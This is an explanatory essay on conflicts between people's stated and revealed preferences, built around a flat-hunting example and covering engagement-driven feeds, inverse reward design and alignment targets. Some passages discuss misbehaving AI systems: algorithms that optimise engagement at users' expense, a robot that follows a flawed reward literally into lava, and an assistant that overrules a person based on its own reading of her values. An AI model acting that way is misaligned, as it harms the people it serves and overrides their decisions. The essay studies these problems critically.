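Even when she has no impulsive side, sessions can get longer while her benefit falls. If the app makes suitable flats harder to find, so that each listing is worth only 1.5 and q rises to 0.9, she views ten listings instead of five and her benefit halves to 5. Moreishness is not always bad, either. If more tempting listings are also more useful, with v = 3 + p, her benefit rises until p reaches about 0.55 and then falls.

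Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell these cases apart. A company could check whether people return less often as their sessions get longer, or ask them afterwards whether they had spent their time well. It could also interrupt the scrolling to suggest a break. If many people then leave, impulse had probably been keeping them there. The paper is purely theoretical, so it shows how engagement and benefit can diverge but not how often they do.

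### What it costs to steer the algorithm

The flat-hunter could try to teach the app what she wants by ignoring listings that merely tempt her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, October 2025) shows when this is worthwhile. In its model, a person's deliberate side decides whether to open an item, and their impulsive side decides how long to look at it. The algorithm optimises for the time people spend looking.

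Suppose that opening a listing for a penthouse she could never afford is worth 3 to her and opening one for a realistic flat is worth 4, but she looks at the penthouse for twice as long. Suppose also that many other users really do prefer penthouses, so the app shows them by default. In the simplest case, refusing one penthouse is enough to change what the app shows her. She gives up 3 now and gets 4 instead of 3 from every later listing. If γ is her discount factor from one listing to the next, refusing is worthwhile when

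4γ/(1 − γ) > 3/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ > 3/4

Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here has to exceed four listings. In general it has to exceed

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the penthouse were worth 3.6, she would have to plan more than ten listings ahead. A user who plans less far ahead opens every penthouse, and the app keeps showing them.

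A button for signalling disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5, she needs a horizon of three listings instead of four, because she can send the signal and still look at some of the penthouses. Shirali assumes that the user knows what each kind of listing is worth to her and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how users behave, and did not test the result on real users.

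Steering also distorts choices in the opposite direction from impulse. If the flat-hunter refuses to look at penthouses in order to train the app, an analyst who takes her refusals at face value will conclude that looking at one has negative value for her, when its value is actually 3.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared an engagement-based ranking with users' own statements. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

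Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site when its algorithm ranked their tweets than when tweets appeared in chronological order. But when asked what they wanted, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. They also judged those political tweets to be 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

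The scrolling model would predict these results if political anger is moreish and most other content is not. But people may also dislike admitting that they enjoy an argument, in which case their ratings would misrepresent what they want. The audit can't separate the two explanations, but Twitter could have done so by offering a setting that hides angry political tweets and seeing whether people left it on. The setting would change what people see, but they would choose it before any particular tweet had tempted them.

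Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's timeline. However, nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers chose from only about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a ranking that drew on all of Twitter might have turned out differently. Still, the result suggests that people's considered wishes can be partisan too.

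### When there is no settled preference

The explanations so far assume the flat-hunter already has a price for ten minutes of commuting. Experiments with simple bets give some support to Nozick's view that people may settle such values only as they decide.

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Result of losing | Average payoff |
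|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36, to win $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36, to win $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone does this and prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. She prefers the safe bet to the long shot, which is worth $5 to her. She also prefers $5 to $3.50, and the safe bet is worth $3.50 to her, so her answers, taken literally, imply that she prefers the safe bet to itself.

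In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain this *preference reversal* away. They suspected that people had too little at stake to think carefully, or named high prices out of a habit of bargaining. So they paid some participants according to their answers, and let people say that they had no preference between two bets. They also used a pricing rule that rewards honesty. The experimenter draws a random offer and buys the bet if the offer is at least as high as the person's price, so asking for too much only means missing good offers. Reversals were at least as common when real money was at stake, and Grether and Plott reported that their attempt had failed.

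Hypothetical bias can't explain these reversals, because both the choices and the prices had real consequences. Random mistakes can't explain them either. Such mistakes should also lead many people to choose the long shot but price the safe bet higher, and that pattern is much rarer.

This probably happens because people pay more attention to the dollars they could win when they have to answer in dollars. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also offering a fixed sum between the two prices, such as $4. Someone who prices the long shot at $5 but would rather have $4 has overpriced it. They found that this overpricing caused most of the reversals, and that only a small share came from circular preferences.

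In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on existing research to argue that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. They note that preferences can differ depending on whether people choose, rate or price the options. Wording also matters, since people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die.

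The flat-hunter might therefore name £175 when a service asks her for a price and make choices that imply £250 when it asks her to choose, without either figure being a distorted version of the other. To check, the service could ask her both ways about several pairs of flats. If her choices consistently imply a higher figure than the one she names, the type of question is probably helping to create her answer. She doesn't make up all her preferences on the spot, though. She will prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical flats however the service asks.

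### Partner preferences

The size of a gap can also depend on how researchers calculate it, as studies of romantic partners show. In a 2008 study, the psychologists Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked students what they wanted in a partner, then observed them at speed-dating events. Men said they cared more about looks than women did, and women said they cared more about earning prospects, but at the events each trait affected men's and women's interest about equally. Students' stated ideals also did little to predict whom they would like.

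*A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching* (2025), a much larger study of 10,358 people in 43 countries, found that people responded more positively to partners who matched their ideals, though the size of the difference depended on the measure.

One measure compared a person's ideals with a partner's qualities across 35 traits at once. When the match was one standard deviation closer, the person felt, on average, 0.19 standard deviations more positive about the partner. Part of this arose because most people want similar traits, such as kindness, and nearly everyone likes partners who have them. Adjusting for this lowered the figure to 0.11. Another measure tested traits one at a time, for example by checking whether people who said that looks mattered more to them responded more strongly to looks. The average effect was only 0.04.

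These figures can all be correct. If the 35 traits were unrelated and each had an effect of 0.04, their combined effect would be √35 × 0.04, or about 0.24. Real traits overlap, so the total should be smaller. Someone's list of ideals can therefore be informative even when no single item predicts much. This may also partly explain why Chen and colleagues found such weak relations when they compared people's priorities for AI responses with their ratings one attribute at a time.

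The worldwide study also compared the average importance people gave to traits with how strongly those traits affected their feelings. Both men and women underestimated how much looks mattered to them, women more than men. Women overestimated the importance of earning potential, while men underestimated it.

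## Deciding what to do when statements and choices conflict

The flat-hunter says she would pay £175 a month to save ten minutes, but her choices imply £250. A service can treat both figures as evidence of what she wants and weigh each by how reliable that kind of evidence is. It may still have to decide which figure should count.

### Weighing a statement against choices

In a simpler version of the conflict, either rent or commuting time matters most to her, and the service initially assigns each a probability of 0.5. She says rent matters most. If such statements are right 70 per cent of the time, the probability that rent is her true criterion rises to 0.70. She then chooses three times between a cheaper flat and a closer one, picking the closer flat twice and the cheaper one once. Each choice has an 80 per cent chance of matching her true criterion.

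If rent is the true criterion, she made two mistakes, and the probability of her choices is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. If it is commuting time, she made one mistake, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. So

P(rent) = (0.70 × 0.032) / (0.70 × 0.032 + 0.30 × 0.128) = 0.37

The cheaper pick cancels one of the closer picks, which leaves one choice that is 80 per cent reliable against one statement that is 70 per cent reliable. The service should therefore lean slightly towards commuting time.

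This calculation treats her mistakes as independent. Suppose instead there is a 20 per cent chance that the closer flats have more flattering photographs, and that these photographs would make her pick the closer flat 80 per cent of the time whatever her criterion.

| Her choices | Probability of rent if mistakes are independent | Probability of rent if the photographs may have swayed her |
|---|---|---|
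| 2 closer, 1 cheaper | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 4 closer, 1 cheaper | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 8 closer, 2 cheaper | 0.0006 | 0.32 |
| 800 closer, 200 cheaper | Practically 0 | 0.32 |

The last column stops falling at 0.32. A thousand choices prove that she usually picks the closer flat, but she would also do that if the photographs were swaying her towards it. If the service knew that they were, her choices would carry no information and the probability would stay at 0.70. The service would learn more from a few choices between flats without photographs. Repeating the question to her has the same weakness, because someone who likes to seem thrifty will say "rent" every time.

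The service also needs a basis for the 70 and 80 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that her behaviour alone can't provide one, and any outside test needs a standard, such as how satisfied tenants are after a year. An AI agent that reads both statements and choices weighs them even if nobody has set the percentages, as both models did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

### Joint estimation in transport economics

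Transport economists have combined stated and revealed preference data since about 1990, when Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published an early method. In their field, "stated preference" usually means a choice between imaginary journeys, not a remark about what matters. Records of real journeys show what people paid for, but fast routes tend to cost more, which makes the effects of price and time hard to separate, and the records can't cover a railway that hasn't been built. In a survey, the researcher can vary price and time separately and include the new railway, but respondents don't have to pay for the journeys they choose.

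The analyst assumes that the same weights w lie behind both kinds of choice, and that one kind may be noisier than the other:

P(A over B, real) = s(w·(x_A − x_B))

P(A over B, imaginary) = s(μ × w·(x_A − x_B))

Here s is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and μ is the scale of the imaginary choices relative to the real ones. The analyst looks for the w and μ that make all the choices together most probable.

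Suppose the flat-hunter's real choices, analysed alone, give weights of 0.4 for each £100 saved and 1.0 for each ten minutes saved, while her imaginary choices give 0.2 and 0.5. The second pair of weights is half the size of the first, but in both, ten minutes is worth £250. Setting μ to 0.5 therefore accounts for the whole difference. An analyst who left out μ would mistake this difference in consistency for a difference in preferences.

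If her imaginary choices give 0.4 and 0.7 instead, they imply a price of £175 for ten minutes. Changing μ can't remove this conflict, because μ multiplies both weights and leaves their ratio the same. The analyst can detect the conflict by checking whether separate weights for each source fit much better than shared ones, and can then let the weight on commuting differ between the sources while sharing the others. This gives two prices for ten minutes. Someone forecasting ticket sales would use the price from real choices, because the forecast is about real choices. A service acting for the flat-hunter would need a different reason to prefer that price.

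Combining statements and choices can still improve prediction, as it did for recommender systems that used both text and past interactions. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues suggest in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* that a review describes characteristics many items share, while an interaction records one choice.

### Inverse reward design

People write instructions with particular situations in mind, and those instructions can fail in other situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied this problem for engineers who write reward functions. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She considers only dirt and grass, so her reward function does not penalise lava, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava.

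The researchers treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average score, under the reward Alice intended, of the behaviour that her written reward produces in the situations she had in mind. β measures how good she is at writing rewards. On maps without lava, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so what Alice wrote is equally likely whichever she meant, and the robot should remain unsure about lava.

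Suppose the flat-hunter writes "find me the cheapest flat" while looking at flats that are all 25 minutes from her office. The cheapest of these, at £1,100, is the best choice whether she cares only about rent or also about her commute. Her agent then finds a flat for £900 that is 90 minutes away. With weights of 0.4 per £100 of rent and 1.0 per 10 minutes of commuting, the distant flat scores 0.8 higher than the £1,100 one if she cares only about rent, but 5.7 lower if she also cares about her commute.

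An agent that averages over the two readings will take the distant flat if it gives the second reading only a 10 per cent chance, since 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 5.7 = 0.15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot judge each plan by the worst reward it could plausibly have. An agent that does this turns down the distant flat. Rewards have no natural zero, so the worst case has to be measured against a baseline, here the £1,100 flat.

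Exact calculation is difficult because it requires working out how well every other reward Alice could have written would have served her. One of the researchers' shortcuts treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in the original situations. The flat-hunter's service could then weigh her instruction against her choices by counting it as β choices among the flats she had in mind when she wrote it.

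In simulations on small maps, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no sensor for lava. Both kinds did worse when they first had to classify each square as a terrain they already knew. The literal robots sometimes mistook lava for the target, while for the others the classification made the intended reward harder to infer. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and a cautious agent might likewise turn down a wonderful flat because it has a feature the flat-hunter never mentioned. The model treats the designer's errors as independent, so it has the same weakness as the first calculation. The researchers did not test the method on people.

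### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to nearly everything a person does in response to a robot, including pushing it away or turning it off. They treat each response as a choice among the responses she could have given:

P(c | r) = exp(β × V(c, r)) / the sum of exp(β × V(c′, r)) over every possible response c′

V(c, r) is the average reward, under the reward function r, of the outcomes that the response c leads to. To use the formula, the service has to specify which other responses the person could have given and what each would have meant.

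| What the flat-hunter does | What she could have done | What each response leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the closer of two flats | Pick the other | The flat she picks |
| Removes "You like balconies" from her profile | Keep it | The flats the agent would pick with that profile |
| Writes "find me the cheapest flat" | Write a different instruction | The flats that instruction would select from those in view |
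| Stops the agent as it makes an offer | Let it continue | No flat, or the flat it was about to take |

Because every row uses the same reward function, the service can multiply the probabilities. Each kind of response can have its own β. In the first example, a 70 per cent statement corresponds to a lead of 0.85 and an 80 per cent choice to a lead of 1.39, so her statement counted about 0.6 times as much as a choice.

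The answer depends on which alternatives the service assumes she considered. If she thought about mentioning her commute and left it out, the omission suggests that it matters little to her, but if she never thought of it, the service can't infer anything from the omission.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that formulas of this kind allow for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. They recommend modelling many of those mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. Under such a model, a choice the flat-hunter made after comparing two flats for ten minutes would count for more than one she made in three seconds. This would help account for hasty choices, but it wouldn't correct for a wish to seem thrifty.

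### Which preference should count

Better inference cannot settle every conflict between statements and choices. Suppose an agent is certain that the flat-hunter would pay an extra £200 a month for a flat ten minutes closer, and equally certain that on a calm evening she would say it was worth no more than £175. The agent still has to decide which of the two to follow when it picks a flat.

One reason to follow her choices over her statements is that she gives something up when she chooses. If she pays £200 for ten minutes, she can't spend that money on anything else, whereas she gives up nothing by saying "£175". Her choices can also reflect considerations she cannot put into words. And an agent that overrules them replaces her judgement with its own or its developer's. These are good reasons when she chooses often and sees the results, as she does with groceries, but they are weaker for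 a flat she will rent once in several years.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that people can choose what is worse for them without making a mistake. His 1977 essay "Rational Fools" distinguished sympathy from commitment. If the flat-hunter lives near her ill father because his comfort makes her happier, she acts from sympathy, and the choice is good for her too. If she does it because she thinks she ought to, and expects to be less happy there, she acts from commitment. Her choice shows what she has decided to do, but not what would make her better off. An agent should probably still find her a flat near her father, so Sen's point counts against inferring her welfare from her choices more than against respecting them. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that his theory of choice did not touch on welfare economics.

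Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, adds that choices are reliable evidence only about situations people have faced, and that people may want less because they have adapted to poor conditions. A renter whom landlords have repeatedly turned away may stop looking at good flats. Asking her might not reveal the problem, since she may sincerely say that a small, damp flat is all she wants.

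The argument for following considered statements is that people can disown their choices. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who takes a drug but wishes that the desire for it did not move him. An observer who records only that he takes the drug misses that wish. Likewise, if the flat-hunter tells an app to stop showing her penthouses, her record of opening them is a poor reason to refuse, because opening them is what she is complaining about. People can also state a decision to change, which their past choices would not show. But her remark about £175 does not disown any choice. She may have misjudged her own price, in which case an agent should use her choices to correct the figure. Before giving her words authority over her choices, the agent should check that she knows what she has been choosing and still objects.

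Another answer is to do what she would want if she were fully informed. This works well when one fact is missing. If the closer flat has damp that the listing does not mention, she would clearly want to know. It is much harder to say what she would want after perfect reflection on how to live. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe changes of value that more information cannot settle. Someone who moves to the country may come to love it, but would have come to love the city if she had stayed, and neither set of preferences is better informed. An agent can also justify nearly any decision by claiming that a better-informed version of her would want it, since no one can ask that hypothetical person.

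The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If changing the order of a list or the default reverses the person's choice, the rule does not rank the two options. An analyst may exclude a choice only with evidence that the person misunderstood what they were choosing. In one of their examples, American visitors to Britain look left before crossing the road and step in front of traffic from the right. This does not show that they wanted to be hit, because they did not see the car.

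Suppose the rule applies to the flat-hunter, and that naming a price binds her just as picking a flat does. If she says she would pay an extra £175 for a flat ten minutes closer, but her picks imply £250, the closer flat is better for her at an extra £150 and worse at an extra £300. At an extra £200, the rule doesn't determine which flat is better. If the analyst then finds from the service's logs that the rent was off the bottom of her screen when she made those picks, the analyst can leave them out and use £175.

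The rule avoids guessing about her ideal self, and it specifies what kind of evidence justifies setting a choice aside. But it often gives no answer, because small changes in presentation can reverse many choices. People will also dispute what counts as a mistake. Choosing a flat whose rent was hidden is clearly a mistake, but choosing one because a good photograph made it look charming could be a misunderstanding or a matter of taste.

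### Whether an AI system should aim at preferences

In November 2026, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden published the working paper *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* through the National Bureau of Economic Research. Alignment means making AI systems reliably act in accordance with people's values. The question in the title could be about whether choices contain enough information to show what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that they do not without further assumptions. The question could also be about whether a system that knew someone's preferences should aim to satisfy them.

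Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, defines alignment as the similarity between an AI agent's preferences and those of the person it acts for. He shows that an analyst can generally measure alignment from the choices of both, and in his model even from the agent's choices alone. This could expose an agent that pursues its own ends. But if the analyst infers the flat-hunter's preferences from her choices, an agent that copied her impulsive choices would be rated as well aligned.

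Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, at least for a general assistant. They make three main points about serving one person:

- A preference is only a ranking. It leaves out the reasons behind it, and without those a system may extend it wrongly to new options. Someone who prefers a quiet flat because she works nights has no need of quiet in the evenings.
- Some options may have no ranking at all. They give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom.
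- Preferences change, sometimes because of what a system shows people. A system that tries to satisfy current preferences may shift them in ways the person would not want.

They propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit when it is unsure what the person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it would help her understand the options and leave the decision to her. If an immediate request conflicted with her values, it would put her values first. It would also let those values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on her behalf.

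They also argue that developers already do something like this. When people compare two AI responses for training, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally like to receive. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the same practice less favourably, as replacing values with preferences based on revealed preference theory.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one thing against another. Most of a flat search is like that. Their criticism applies more to an assistant that will advise the flat-hunter for twenty years on where to live, whom to see and what work to do, because its advice will help form the preferences it is supposed to serve.

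Under the proposal, a good assistant still has to learn what each person wants, and her choices are evidence of it. But "a good assistant" can mean different things to different people, so the proposal calls for everyone affected to negotiate the standards. An assistant that puts her values ahead of her requests can also overrule her based on its own reading of those values, much like one that appeals to her informed self. For a conflict such as £175 against £250, the proposed standard points towards telling her about it.

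### Showing the person the conflict

The service could say, "You told us ten minutes was worth £175 a month to you. Your recent choices suggest about £250. Which should we use?" She might choose one figure, or explain that she pays more only when the journey avoids a change of train. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be important for using a robot's uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the idea by asking the designer to compare possible reward functions, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes questions about the situations where the system is least certain.

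Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do. In the first example, the probability that rent was her true criterion fell to 0.37, so a service that acts on commuting time has a 37 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose a lease based on the wrong criterion would cost her the equivalent of £480 over a year. The expected loss is 0.37 × £480, or about £178. Asking takes a few seconds and, if her answer is right 90 per cent of the time, reduces the expected loss to £48, a saving of about £130. If the service is only sorting a list and a bad order wastes 20p worth of her time, asking could save at most about 7p.

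That saving depends on her answer adding something new. If she repeats what she said before, for the same reason, the service learns nothing. It should therefore show her the actual pairs of flats along with the two figures. But once she sees £250, she may adopt it because it looks like a measurement, just as people may adopt a criterion that a service suggests. She may also dislike learning how closely the service has tracked her.

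She needs to be able to say that she does not know. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti let people say that they could not rank two options, and rewarded them according to preferences estimated from their other choices. About 40 per cent of people said so at least once, although such answers were rare overall. When people were forced to choose, they were inconsistent and reversed their choices more often. If a service insists on a figure between £175 and £250, she may give one that she would not give again the next day.

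The service can avoid most of these drawbacks by asking her only when the answer would change what it does. Both of her figures imply that a flat ten minutes closer is worth an extra £150 but not an extra £300. The service needs to interrupt her only when the extra rent is between £175 and £250. Even then, a flat at an extra £200 may go to another tenant while the service waits for her reply.
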